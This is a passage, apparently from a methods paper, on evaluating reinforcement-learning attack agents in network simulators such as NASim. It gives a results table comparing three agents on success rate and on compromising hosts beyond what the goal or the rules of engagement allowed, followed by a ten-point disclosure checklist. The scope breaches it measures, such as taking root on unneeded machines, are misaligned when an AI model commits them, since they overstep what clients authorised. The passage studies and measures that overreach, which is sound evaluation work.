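| | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
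|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (95% interval) | 95% (91–97) | 95% (91–97) | 40% (33–47) |
| Mean excess hosts, all episodes (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.41–0.99) | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) | 0.66 (0.49–0.83) |
| Mean excess hosts, successes | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Mean excess hosts, failures | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Episodes with any excess | 10% | 70% | 26% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 7 | 1 | 3 |
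| Mean attempted excess | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Mean excess hosts with root | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Mean excess privilege, needed hosts | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Episodes with a scope breach | 10% | 0% (upper bound 1.5%) | 22% |
| Attributable disruption | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Mean excess hosts, lowest and highest of 10 training runs | 0.0–1.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.3–1.1 |

Most clients would choose Q. It breaks into one unneeded machine in most attacks, but always the second DMZ server, which the rules permit, and its other training runs behave alike. P's method sometimes produces an agent that breaks into no unneeded machines and sometimes one worse than P, so its developers should find out what differs between those runs before anyone uses it. R's small mean excess is the least informative number in the table. The table keeps the disruption row, although NASim has no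 users, because omitting it could suggest that the agents disturbed nothing.

### What to disclose

This list extends the disclosures that Rice and colleagues ask for in CAGE 4 tables and adapts them to attack agents:

1. **Agent.** Give the checkpoint's hash, the code version and the number of training runs, and explain how you chose the run in the table. Choosing the tidiest of ten would understate the method's excess.
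2. **Network.** Give the simulator version, the scenario file or generator settings, and the number of hosts on each network and the number the goal required.
3. **Goal and knowledge.** Name the sensitive hosts, the starting position and everything the agent knew at the start, including what it could have memorised in training.
4. **Scope.** Print the rules in full, say whether the agent could observe them, and say whether scans count.
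5. **Seeds and spread.** List the network, policy and training seeds, the number of episodes, the step limit and whether the agent sampled its actions. State what each ± is a spread of. One published table gives KEEP's score a ±1.42, which is the spread between the averages of three runs. The spread between single episodes for that defender is 49 to 83 points, and both appear in the literature with the same symbol.
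6. **Counting rules.** Say whether the count covers hosts ever held or held at the end, how it treats phished and recaptured hosts, and which minimal compromise set it uses when several fit. Fix any weights before the first run.
7. **Actions.** Say whether counts refer to requested or executed actions, and whether the agent had an action mask. Simon and colleagues block attacks on undiscovered or unreachable hosts and exploits that don't suit the host, so their agents can't make many of the failed attempts that an unmasked agent would.
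8. **Defender and users.** Name the defender, and for disruption describe the matched run without the attacker.
9. **Scripted attackers.** Report the planner, the sweeper and the random policy on the same networks.
10. **Training signal.** State which of the published measures, if any, the agent's reward included.
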